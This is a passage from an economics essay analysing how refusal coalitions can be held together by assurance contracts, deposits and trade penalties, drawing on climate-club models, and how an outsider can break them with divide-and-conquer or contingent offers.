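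Signing is the dominant strategy only if the contract requires everyone to sign. If it requires eight signatures and eight others have signed, a ninth person gets 12.5 by staying out and about 9 by signing. The bonus still keeps the contract from failing because of pessimism, since a person who expects it to fail will sign to collect the money. But two people free ride, as they do under an eight-of-ten clause.

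Organisers also rarely know how much each person would gain. Tabarrok considers a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable contract then requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds only half the time. Under the paper's profit formula, an organiser who approaches 100 people can expect to collect about 2 units, after bonuses, towards a good worth about 50 to the group. With 10,000 people, the figures are about 20 and 5,000. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* explains that the difficulty is finding many people who all value the good above some minimum. A ten-of-ten refusal contract has the same problem, since it fails if even one person would lose by a successful refusal.

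The bonus does not keep members in the coalition once the contract is in force. When all ten have signed, nobody can collect it, and a member can again get 13.5 instead of 10 by accepting the outsider's terms. This hardly matters for a streetlight, because the organiser can collect the money in advance and spend it once enough people have signed. But a refusal lasts months or years, so a signature is only a promise about future behaviour. Tabarrok assumes that someone can enforce the contract.

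The bonus does not solve the holdout problem either. If the tenth person declines to sign, the other nine can take their bonuses and then agree among themselves to refuse. The tenth gets 13.5, so signing was not the best choice for that person. Signing is dominant only if people expect a failed contract to end the attempt.

### Deposits that a defector loses

A deposit gives members a reason to keep their word after signing. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, proposed that each member first deposit money with a neutral institution. If everyone does so, the institution refunds the members who make their agreed contribution and keeps the deposits of those who don't. If anyone fails to pay a deposit, the institution returns every deposit and there is no agreement.

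The deposit has to be larger than the gain from defecting. If a unit of contribution costs a member *a* and brings that member a benefit of *b*, and the agreed contribution is *c*, the deposit must exceed (*a* − *b*)*c*. In the ten-member example, refusing costs 4.5 and brings the refuser 1, so the deposit must exceed 3.5. A deposit of 4 gives these payoffs:

| Others who refuse | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting and losing the deposit |
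|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Refusing is better by 0.5 in every row, so members do not have to trust one another to go on refusing. They also no longer depend on the threat to end the coalition, because a member that leaves gets 9.5 instead of 10 even if the other nine carry on. An outsider can still make accepting better than refusing if it improves its offer enough.

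The deposit does not ensure that people join. Each person gains if all ten pay, but if at least two others do not pay, one person's deposit makes no difference. When the institution keeps a small fee, Gerber and Wichardt find exactly two equilibria, one in which everybody pays a deposit and one in which nobody does. A refund bonus for those who paid could remove the second equilibrium. But nine people could still set up a deposit scheme without the tenth, so the holdout problem remains.

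### Who holds the money, and for how long

Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a possible holder of countries' deposits. It would only have to resist demands to return the money, not extract it from an unwilling government. They add that members could be required to prove that they had contributed. This works better for payments than for refusals, because a country can produce a receipt for money it has spent, but a worker or data owner would struggle to prove that they had never dealt with the outsider. The holder might therefore have to monitor members more closely than the proposal suggests.

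In the published version of *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt 2009), members get their deposits back as soon as they contribute. A refusal has no such point of completion. Returning the money early removes the deterrent to defection, but few members will want to pay a deposit they never get back. The 2007 paper suggests dividing a large task into periods, with deposits returned and renewed after each one. This would suit a refusal better, but every renewal gives each member another chance to hold out.

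Members must also be able to afford the deposit. If *e* is the most that a member can spend, the agreed contribution can be no larger than *e*/(2*a* − *b*). In the example, a member has to do without 4.5 and tie up at least another 3.5, for a total of at least 8. This could exclude people who already live on little, such as workers on strike. Shorter periods would help, because if the gain from defecting builds up evenly over a year, a monthly deposit needs to be only slightly more than a twelfth of 3.5.

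### Damages after a breach

Members could instead promise to pay damages if they defect. If payment were certain, the damages would need to exceed 3.5, just as a deposit would. If the others have only an even chance of proving the breach and collecting the money, the damages must exceed 7, and if the chance is one in four, they must exceed 14. A deposit removes the risk that a defector will not pay, but not the risk that nobody notices the defection. If half of all defections go unnoticed, the deposit must also exceed 7.

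Damages that only compensate for actual losses may also be too small to deter defection if few members claim them. A single defection costs each of the nine other members 1. If all nine recovered their losses, the defector would pay 9, more than it gained by leaving. But each member has only 1 to gain from a claim, and if only three claim, the defector is still ahead by 0.5. Members can avoid this by fixing the sum in advance and having one body collect it, but they would still need a court or other authority with power over the defector. Gerber and Wichardt designed the deposit for cases such as climate treaties, where no such authority exists.

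### If the coalition collapses

A deposit agreement also has to settle what happens to the money if the refusal ends. Returning every deposit would weaken the deterrent. A member who expects everyone else to accept the outsider's terms would get 4.5 and the deposit back by accepting too, compared with 1 by refusing alone, so mass defection would be an equilibrium again. If defectors always lose their deposits, accepting gives only 0.5 and refusing alone still gives 1, so nobody has a reason to follow the others.

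That rule is harsh on loyal members, because a person whose partners had all left would have to keep refusing alone to save the deposit. A better rule would release members who were still refusing when membership fell below the threshold and return their deposits, while those who had already left would forfeit theirs. Members could then stop once the coalition had failed, but would still have a reason not to leave before then.

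The remaining members have less reason to forgive a defector than they do under a minimum-participation clause, because keeping the deposit costs them nothing, and they might want a share of it. If nine members divide a deposit of 4, each gets about 0.44, which does not make up for the 1 that each loses when someone defects. With a deposit above 9, they would gain from a defection and might encourage one. They would also profit if the holder wrongly took a deposit of any size from someone who was still refusing, so they should not decide who has defected.

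## Trade penalties on those who stay out: models and simulations

Deposits require members to lock money away and trust whoever holds it. Members who already trade with one another can instead agree to tax or ban trade with anyone who stays out. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an external penalty because it comes from a relationship outside the agreement. The penalty in a minimum-participation clause is internal, because members respond to a departure by giving up the refusal itself.

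### How a penalty creates a tipping point

Suppose that the refusers in the ten-member example also stop trading with the accepters, and that each accepter loses 1 for every trading partner who leaves. Assume for now that the refusers lose nothing by cutting off trade.

| Others who refuse | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting, no penalty | Payoff from accepting, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
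| 9 | 10 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An accepter still gains 1 from each refusal but now loses 1 to each refuser, so accepting is worth 4.5 however many people refuse. Refusing is worth more than that once at least four others refuse.

With the penalty, each person wants to refuse if enough others do and to accept if they don't, which economists call a coordination problem. Refusal by all ten is stable, because anyone who left would see their payoff drop from 10 to 4.5. Acceptance by all ten is also stable, because a lone refuser gets only 1. If five people refuse, they want to continue and the other five want to join, so the coalition grows to ten. If three refuse, they want to stop and nobody wants to join. If four refuse, they want to stop but the accepters want to join, so the result depends on who moves first.

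The full coalition can also withstand joint departures. In the original example, four people who left together got 10.5 each. With the penalty, each member of a group that leaves gets 4.5, whatever the group's size.

A lighter penalty raises the tipping point. If each lost partner lowers an accepter's payoff by 0.5, refusing is the better choice only when at least eight others refuse. If the loss per partner is below about 0.39, refusing is never the better choice.

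### Getting past the threshold

Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, modelled governments that supply a global public good while their countries trade with one another. In this model, a credible threat of trade sanctions, combined with a minimum-participation clause, can sustain full cooperation. Every country then joins, and no country restricts trade. If the rules forbid such threats, countries supply too little of the public good. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, also combines a trade penalty with a participation threshold.

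The clause deals with the outcome in which nobody refuses. Suppose that neither the refusal nor the penalty takes effect until five of the ten people have signed. If fewer than four others sign, a person gets 4.5 whether or not they sign. If four or more others sign, that person gets at least 5 by signing and 4.5 by staying out. Signing is therefore sometimes better and never worse. If signing itself slightly lowers a person's payoff, the group may still need a refund bonus to persuade people who expect too few others to sign.

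A clause that requires five members is also credible, whereas one that requires all ten is not, because nine members would rather waive it if the tenth stayed out. The five-member clause alone produces a coalition of only five, but adding the trade penalty leads the other five to join.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

Cutting off a trading partner usually hurts both sides. Suppose nine people refuse and one accepts, and each refuser who cuts off the accepter loses 0.2. The accepter will rejoin the refusal if its losses exceed 3.5, which happens when four of the nine cut it off. Its return is worth 1 to every refuser, including the five who kept trading with it. Each of the nine would therefore rather let others impose the penalty, so free riding becomes a problem again. If the accepter won't return whatever they do, all nine are better off trading with it.

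Members could make enforcement an obligation and penalise those who neglect it. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes applying the club's tariffs to delinquent members as well as non-members, although developing countries with low emissions could face lower rates. But penalising a delinquent member may also be costly, so someone needs a reason to impose that penalty too. The threat is much more credible if members do not lose by carrying it out.

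Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a threat to embargo free riders in a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the environmental damage they suffer. Depending on the values they assumed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases it would have held a global agreement together, but the threat was not credible. Payments among the members made it credible in only some of those cases.

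### A climate club with small tariffs

A small tariff can pass the test because it may benefit the country that imposes it. When a country that imports a lot taxes foreign goods, it buys fewer of them, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of the trade. The country therefore collects revenue partly at the sellers' expense.

Nordhaus designed a climate club around this effect. Members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods. A tax on the carbon in imports would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so the tax would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

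The model divides the world into 15 regions and uses data for 2011. Nordhaus ran it with all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. For each combination, he searched for a club that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. The carbon price always equalled the assumed worldwide damage from one more ton of emissions.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
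|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | All regions join at tariffs of 2 percent or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90 percent of the possible gain at tariffs of 5 percent or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at a tariff of 10 percent |

No region joins at any carbon price if the tariff is zero. Nordhaus also ran the model without a tariff starting with a coalition of the countries that originally had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. That coalition collapsed in every run.

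A higher target carbon price makes joining more expensive but does not increase the penalty for staying out. At medium tariff rates, a target of $100 leads to a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because most countries choose to pay the tariffs rather than join. Canada joins in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff, but South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, joins in only 45 percent.

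### Who profits from the penalties

The calculation for the United States shows why such small tariffs are enough. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Of this change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from imposing tariffs on the countries still outside.

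Most of the incentive in this example is therefore the profit from penalising others, which disappears once everyone has joined. Members then have reason to stay only if being the sole country outside would cost them more than they would save by leaving. Nordhaus puts this cost at $10 billion a year for the United States at a 2 percent tariff, a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

If penalties are profitable for those who impose them, a coalition could also start with one member and would not need a minimum-participation clause. At a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even if it were the club's only member. In the ten-member example, if a refuser gained 0.4 from penalising each accepter, a lone refuser would get 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, slightly more than by accepting.

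This result assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, which leaves part of the problem to an outside authority. He also warns that the danger to the trading system could be serious, and presents the simulations as an extended example rather than a draft treaty.

### Larger models with retaliation

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let non-members retaliate. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using data for 2014. A core group founds the club, and members set the import and export taxes on non-members that benefit members most. These taxes are typically around 17 percent, far above the tariffs in the earlier study. Non-members then set the taxes on members that benefit non-members most. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest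 carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions | Share of the cut under ideal carbon prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Retaliation does not prevent a worldwide club in this model, but the club is ambitious only if its founders are large trading powers. Even the largest core cannot bring the price close to the ideal of $156.

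The club also grows by tipping, because each group of countries that joins increases the penalty on those still outside. When the EU and the United States start it with a price of $53, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Australia and India join last. At a higher price, some countries never join.

The tariffs work because countries can avoid them by joining. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also simulated carbon border taxes that each country sets for its own benefit, with no exemption for members. These achieved only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon prices could.

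Full participation is harder to get in the model from Bourany's *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (2025). Bourany looked for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that would do the most for world welfare. The best club has a tax of $110 per ton and a 50 percent tariff on non-members, and it leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If free riding were not a problem, the best tax would be $130 per ton and every country would pay it.

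A higher tariff would not bring in the four missing countries. The most a country can lose from trade penalties is what it gains from trade, and these countries are relatively closed to trade. They export oil and gas, but the club's tariff does not cover fuel. They would join only if the carbon tax were very low.

Retaliation can weaken or strengthen the club in Bourany's model, depending on its scale. If non-members respond with tariffs a tenth as high as those they face, the best carbon tax falls below $100. If they respond in full, a large club can threaten a trade war so damaging that everyone joins, with a carbon tax of $131 and a tariff of 100 percent that nobody pays. This second result is less convincing because a planner sets the tariff in advance, whether or not members would want to impose it, and non-members follow a fixed rule instead of choosing their best response.

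Both newer models support the 2015 study's main finding that penalties tied to membership can hold a large coalition together, but they use much higher tariffs, and their clubs fall short of the ideal carbon price. All three studies also assume that governments pursue national welfare as the model measures it, so none of them can predict how voters or ministers would react to a trade war.

### When a refusal coalition can use the device

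Members of a refusal coalition can use trade penalties only if they control something that leavers need. Firms in the same supply chain may be able to use them, because they buy from and sell to one another. People who boycott the same product mostly don't trade with one another, so a person who leaves has little to lose. Boycotters would first have to create something members want to keep, such as a marketplace that only members can use.

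Trade penalties also work only if leavers cannot replace the trade they lose. In the climate models, a country outside the club can still trade freely with other non-members, but there are fewer of them as the club grows. AI agents could provide an alternative that does not shrink as the club grows. They could sell a leaver the services it used to buy from members, and perhaps buy what it used to sell to members.

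The next table uses the ten-member example again, in which an accepter loses 1 for each lost partner, but now agents can replace part of that loss.

| Share of the loss that agents replace | Penalty from each refuser | Others who must refuse before refusing pays | Payoff from leaving nine refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 9 | 9.9 |
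| 75% | 0.25 | No number is enough | 11.25 |

Once agents can replace more than about 61 percent of the loss, a member gets more by leaving than the 10 it gets by staying, and the penalty no longer keeps all ten in the coalition. The coalition becomes fragile before that point. With no replacement, the remaining members want to leave only after six others have left. At 50 percent replacement, three departures are enough, and at 60 percent, one is enough.

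Members may also find the penalty harder to carry out. If they also refuse to buy from the agents, they cannot use the agents to replace the trade they lose by cutting off a leaver. Better agents would then reduce the leaver's loss but not the members'. The coalition's leverage over the AI may also weaken if θ, the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation, rises as the agents improve.

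Bourany's fossil-fuel producers are the nearest parallel in these models to leavers who need little from the members. The club could still bring them in with a tariff of about 30 percent on oil and gas, which they depend on selling. Similarly, a refusal coalition would have to find something that agents could not provide or buy, perhaps access to a port or land, a professional licence, or customers who insist on dealing with people. Control over several of these depends on property or licensing law, so a coalition that relies on them still needs a government to uphold its rights, even if no government enforces the refusal.

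Even a well-chosen penalty has a maximum, and an outsider can offer a member more than that. When all ten members are refusing and nothing replaces lost trade, the outsider has to add more than 5.5 to its ordinary terms to win over the first member. It needs to add about 1 less for the second, because one fewer member is left to impose the penalty.

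## Models of an outsider who pays members to leave

The cost of breaking the coalition is the smallest total an outsider must pay to end the refusal. For a given device, this cost can be high or almost nothing, depending on whether the outsider can treat members differently and whether it can make one member's payment depend on what the others do. Much of the theory comes from antitrust economics, where the outsider is a monopolist and the group is its customers.

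### Customers who sign away a rival

Suppose a monopolist asks each customer to sign a contract promising not to buy from anyone else. If enough customers sign, no rival can profitably enter the market, and everyone keeps paying the monopoly price. The customers would do better if they all refused to sign.

Lawyers and economists of the Chicago School doubted that a monopolist could profit from such contracts. A monopoly price costs a customer more than it brings the seller, because the customer also buys less. If the customer loses 14 and the seller gains 10, the seller will not pay the 14 it would take to get the customer to sign.

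Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, argued that one customer usually cannot bring in a rival alone. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 of them to produce at a competitive cost. Once 86 have signed exclusive contracts with the incumbent, the remaining 14 are too few. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and may do so without payment. But if the customers expect one another to refuse, they all refuse.

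The monopolist does not need such expectations if it can approach customers publicly, one after another. In a second example, Rasmusen and colleagues assume that the monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers to sign. Paying 14 to each of 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 that the monopoly is worth. But if it pays the first 70 customers 14 each, 980 in total, it needs only 20 more signatures. It would be willing to pay 280 for them, because the monopoly over the remaining 30 customers is worth 300. Those 30 can see that refusing will not prevent the monopoly, so they sign for nothing.

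Even 980 is more than the monopolist has to pay. Ten customers can refuse without stopping it. If nine had already refused, it could still succeed by paying 66 customers 14 each, after which the others would see that the outcome was settled. The total of 924 is less than 1,000, so the monopolist would go ahead. The first customer can work this out and will therefore sign for a token payment, as will everyone who follows. Segal reports a more general result from his work with Michael Whinston, that exclusion at no cost may be the only equilibrium outcome when customers decide in turn. If they decide simultaneously, there can also be an equilibrium in which they all refuse, which all of them prefer.

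Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied to Segal and Whinston in a paper also titled *Naked Exclusion*. They thanked them for improving the analysis but kept its two main conclusions: exclusion is normally too expensive to be worthwhile, though it can be profitable and harmful under limited conditions, one of which concerns the scale at which firms can operate. Landeo and Spier (2009), in another paper with the same title, later tested the theory in the laboratory.

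The ten-member refusal has a counterpart to the scale condition, because refusing is worthwhile only if at least five members refuse. Once an outsider has paid enough members to leave that fewer than five remain, it does not have to pay the rest.

### Offering more to some members than to others

Segal gives a general reason why an outsider can profit from breaking a valuable refusal. If the outsider makes public offers that are just good enough for everyone to accept, its profit is the total payoff of all the parties, including itself, minus what each member could get by being the only one to reject. If each acceptance makes holding out less rewarding, the outsider has a reason to sign up more people than would be best for all the parties together. One of Segal's examples, taken from earlier work by Neeman, is the "yellow-dog" contract, in which a worker agrees not to join a union that would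 strengthen all the workers' bargaining position.

The next table shows how much the outsider must add to its ordinary terms to win over one member of the ten-member coalition. The clause requires all ten to refuse, the trade penalty costs an accepter 1 unit for each member still refusing, and the deposit is 10 units that a defector always loses. These are break-even amounts, so the outsider has to offer slightly more.

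| Others who refuse | Clause requiring all ten | Trade penalty | Deposit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the outsider had to make everyone the same offer, the clause and the penalty would both be expensive to overcome. As long as the offer is below 5.5, the members can all keep refusing, and none of them gains by leaving alone. Above 5.5, they all accept, and the outsider pays 55, which is also the amount the members lose when the refusal collapses.

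An outsider that can treat members differently pays much less. Under the clause, it pays 5.5 to one member, whose departure releases the others from their obligation. Under the trade penalty, it can pay six members to leave one after another, for 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a total of 18. The last four then leave without payment. An outsider that gains 30 from the end of the refusal would therefore break either coalition, although the members lose 55 before its payments.

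Economists call such unequal or sequential offers divide and conquer. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens if a buyer must offer everyone the same contracts, or cannot count on sellers to settle on the outcome it prefers. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, found, for a large class of models, the best order in which to approach unequal agents. The first agent gets an offer worth accepting whatever the others do, the second gets one worth accepting as long as the first accepts, and so on. The six payments in the example work the same way.

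The total of 18 depends on members not looking ahead. Suppose instead that they do, and that each gets a single public offer in turn. The outsider can tolerate four members turning down its offers, because four people will not keep refusing alone. If the first four turned it down, it would have to buy all six of the others, for 18. When ending the refusal is known to be worth more than that to the outsider, none of the earlier members can save the refusal by turning down an offer, so they all accept token payments. Foresight made larger coalitions stable when the only danger was members leaving of their own accord, but here it lets an outsider who could pay the 18 end the refusal for much less.

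### Members who can coordinate

In the simultaneous case, the monopolist's customers could protect themselves if they all expected one another to refuse. Genicot and Ray ruled out coordination failure to see whether a group that can talk and agree on its best course would be safe, but the outsider still profits in their model.

When the outsider can approach each person only once, there is a single equilibrium. Its good initial offers differ between recipients, and the first of the later, sequential offers is sharply lower than the last initial one. Payments in the trade-penalty example follow a similar pattern, declining across six members, while the last four receive nothing.

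When the outsider can return to the same people, several equilibria are possible, and the longest delay that members can force grows without limit as they become more patient. But Genicot and Ray show that members' average discounted payoff stays below the value of staying free, by a margin that does not shrink to zero as patience increases.

Even if the members talk to one another, each person's alternative to signing still gets worse as others sign. The members would have to find a way to make the loss from leaving independent of how many others leave.

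### Why a deposit costs more to overcome

If a defector always forfeits a deposit, the outsider must pay each member 6.5, however many have already left, and gains nothing by choosing the order in which it pays them. Paying all ten to leave costs 65. Paying six costs 39, but the other four would still join in the refusal to keep their deposits, whereas under the trade penalty they would not.

This makes the refusal expensive to break, but it does not protect the members if the outsider is willing to pay. Each would end up with the ordinary terms plus the extra payment minus the lost deposit, or 4.5 + 6.5 − 10 = 1, much less than the 4.5 they would have got if they had never formed a coalition. They accept anyway because a member who refuses while the other nine leave also gets only 1. The 100 units of forfeited deposits go to whoever is entitled to them under the agreement.

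The figure of 65 also depends on the deposit. With a deposit of *d*, the outsider must pay 10(*d* − 3.5) to buy out every member.

| Deposit per member | Cost of buying all ten |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 5.3 | 18 |
| 9 | 55 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 23.5 | 200 |

A deposit of 4 is enough to stop free riding, but an outsider would pay slightly less to overcome it than to overcome the all-or-nothing clause. To deter an outsider who gains 200 if the refusal ends, each member would have to deposit at least 23.5. That is more than twice what a member gets from a full refusal, and many groups could not afford it.

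A coalition is cheaper to break if its loyal members get their deposits back when it fails. Suppose the deposit is 10 and the agreement refunds everyone still refusing when the number of refusers falls below five. The outsider could buy five members for 6.5 each. The sixth would ask for 10.5, because leaving would mean losing the deposit and ending a refusal worth 5 to that member. The total is 43, again assuming members do not look ahead. If the agreement instead releases everyone as soon as one member leaves, the outsider has to buy only one, for 15.5. Adding an all-or-nothing clause to the deposit cuts the cost of breaking the coalition by about three-quarters.

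### Promises that cost nothing when they succeed

The outsider does not have to pay the high amounts in the top row of the first table if it can make a contingent offer, which promises them only to members who leave while the others stay. Under the all-or-nothing clause, it could promise each member 5.6 for being the only one to leave, and 0.1 for leaving if anyone else does too.

| What the other nine do | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting the contingent offer |
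|---|---|---|
| All nine refuse | 10 | 10.1 |
| At least one accepts | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Each member does better by accepting, whatever the others do. All ten therefore accept, and because nobody is the only one to leave, the outsider pays each the token 0.1, or 1 in total. It can make that total as small as it likes by lowering the token payment. The members get 4.6 instead of 10.

The outsider's offer is a dominant assurance contract in reverse. The outsider promises a bonus to members who leave the refusal if too few leave, and pays almost nothing if everyone leaves.

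The method also works against the trade penalty. The outsider promises slightly more than 5.5 to a member who leaves while nine others refuse, slightly more than 4.5 if eight others refuse, and so on down to slightly more than 0.5 if four do. If three or fewer others refuse, the outsider promises nothing, because accepting the ordinary terms is better than refusing. Everyone accepts, and since no one is left refusing, the outsider pays nothing.

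A general result in Segal explains why. If a buyer can make its dealings with each person depend on what the others choose, it can threaten anyone who rejects with the worst possible outcome. Segal adds in a footnote that the buyer can make acceptance by everyone the only equilibrium by promising large enough payments if somebody else rejects. Nobody rejects in equilibrium, so the buyer never has to make these payments, however large they are.

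*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows the same weakness in committees. An outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose each of three members would lose 10 if a proposal passed. The outsider could promise 10.1 to a member whose yes vote decides the result and 0.1 for any other yes vote. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays only 0.3 to pass a proposal that causes the members a combined loss of 30.

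A version of this called the "P + epsilon" attack, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015, is well known among designers of blockchain voting systems. In the simplest case, people report some fact to a system that pays *P* to those who agree with the majority. An attacker promises slightly more than *P* to anyone who gives a false answer and ends up in the minority. A false answer now pays at least as well whatever the others do, so everyone gives one. The false answers are then in the majority, so the system pays for them and the attacker owes nothing.

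Contingent offers achieve nothing against the deposit, because a member who leaves loses 10 units however many of the nine others leave. If the outsider succeeds, everyone else has left, so the bottom row of the first table applies and the outsider must still pay 6.5.

The next table compares the devices. In the middle column, the outsider makes public offers to one member at a time, and the members do not look ahead.

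| Device | Same offer to every member | Different offers to different members | Contingent offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five members refusing | 2.5 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| Clause requiring all ten | 55 | 5.5 | Almost 0 |
| Trade penalty | 55 | 18 | Almost 0 |
| Deposit of 10, never returned to a defector | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The clause and the penalty deter a member from leaving only as long as other members stay. They can therefore stop free riding completely and still give almost no protection against an outsider that can make contingent offers.

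### Whether members would believe the promise

Contingent offers work only if members believe that the outsider would pay the large sums if it had to. But once a single departure has ended the refusal under the all-or-nothing clause, the outsider has what it wanted and gains nothing by paying the defector 5.6.

If members doubt the outsider's promise, it has to promise more but does not necessarily have to pay more. If they think there is an even chance that it will keep its word, it must promise a sole defector slightly more than 11 instead of 5.5. It still pays only the token amounts if everyone leaves. Members who do not believe the promise at all have to be paid in advance, which brings the cost back to 5.5 for the clause and 18 for the penalty.

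The outsider could remove the doubt by lodging a fairly small sum with a third party. Under the clause, it would owe at most 5.6 if one member left, or 1 if all ten did. Under the trade penalty, it would owe the most, about 10.5, if exactly three members left and each was due slightly more than 3.5. It would get this money back if the plan worked, whereas breaking the deposit scheme takes 65 that it does not get back. Evidence on how agents bargain would have to show whether AI agents can make such promises and whether people would believe them.

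The coalition is not helped much if some members miss the outsider's offer by accident. Suppose the outsider makes its contingent offer against the trade penalty, and each member has a 10 percent chance of never seeing it and therefore continuing to refuse. The outsider would sometimes owe money because too few members had left, but its expected payment is only about 0.05. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected payment is about 1.8, still a tenth of the cost of buying six members openly.

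In large groups, accidents are more of a problem for the coalition itself. Segal considers a buyer whose plan depends on each person believing that a single rejection would change the whole outcome. If each person has a small chance of failing to respond, and the group is large enough for many such failures, one more rejection hardly matters and the plan stops working. An all-or-nothing clause depends on the same belief. If 1,000 members each have a 1 percent chance of leaving by accident, the chance that nobody leaves is about 0.004 percent, so the outsider could simply wait for someone to leave.

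### Offers made in secret

Divide and conquer can cost the outsider more when the offers are secret. Suppose the outsider approaches six members privately under the trade penalty, and each assumes that the other nine are still refusing. Each then asks for 5.5, so the total is 33 instead of the 18 it would be with public offers. Public offers are cheaper because each departure makes the next member less confident that the refusal will hold.

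Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, concluded that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and people hold "passive" beliefs. Beliefs are passive when someone who gets an unexpected offer does not change their mind about what the others have been offered.

In Segal's comparison, private offers lead to a better total outcome when departures harm holdouts more than those who have already accepted. Exclusive dealing is one of his examples, and the trade penalty also fits, since an accepter gets 4.5 no matter how many others leave. For such cases, Segal suggests legal limits on the buyer's ability to make public commitments. Private offers make no difference in the original refusal example, where each departure lowers every other person's payoff by 1, whether or not they have accepted.

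An outsider might try to get the benefit of public offers by privately telling each member that the others have already given in. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who according to a witness tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects their vote to matter less and may accept a smaller bribe. Members who can check with one another are harder to deceive.

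Secrecy does not always favour the group. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) models a buyer that can contract with one party but not with another whose decisions also matter. If the buyer wants to be certain of the outcome, it may do strictly better with a private contract than with a public one.

Secrecy is also a poor defence against contingent offers. Members will accept such an offer whether they expect the other nine to all refuse or all leave, so their beliefs about one another's offers do not matter. However, the outsider needs a count of defectors that members trust, because otherwise it could avoid paying by claiming that others had left too.

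Hiding the members' choices from the outsider would be more effective, because the outsider could not then base payments on who had left or how many had. A committee can hide its members' choices with a secret ballot, but someone who breaks a refusal usually does so by supplying the outsider with work or data, which the outsider will almost certainly notice.

### Matching the offer and sharing the gains

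The members who stay lose when somebody leaves, so they could pay a tempted member to remain. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns bidding for votes, either with money paid in advance or with promises that depend on who wins. A coalition that matches the outsider's offers is in a similar contest.

Under the all-or-nothing clause, if one member leaves, the other nine lose 5.5 each, or 49.5 in total. If they would spend all of that to keep the tenth, the outsider has to offer 55 instead of 5.5. Under the trade penalty, the cost of buying six members in turn also rises to 55 if the remaining refusers match each offer up to the amount they would lose. Matching therefore makes the outsider pay the full value of the refusal to the group, as a rule against unequal offers would.

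However, each of the nine would rather let the others pay, so the counteroffer has its own free-rider problem. Members may also invent offers to get paid for staying. And if the outsider makes a contingent offer to all ten at once, nobody is left to finance the counteroffers. The members would have to pay deposits into a common fund and get them back for refusing.

The members could instead agree to share whatever the outsider pays. If a sole defector must divide the payment equally among all ten, it keeps a tenth, so the outsider has to offer 55 to leave it with 5.5. Sharing works against an ordinary offer under the clause, as long as something makes the defector share. It is less effective against a contingent offer. The outsider would have to promise a sole defector 55 and would need ten times the reserve to be believed, but it would still pay almost nothing if everyone left.

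Similar remedies appear in work on lawsuits. Che and Spier (2008) study a defendant facing several plaintiffs, who can each go to court more cheaply if the others do too. The defendant can settle for less than the claims are jointly worth by making unequal offers. The plaintiffs can do better by paying one another, voting on offers or promising to reject discriminatory ones. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) discuss divide-and-conquer tactics more widely, including in labour and antitrust law.

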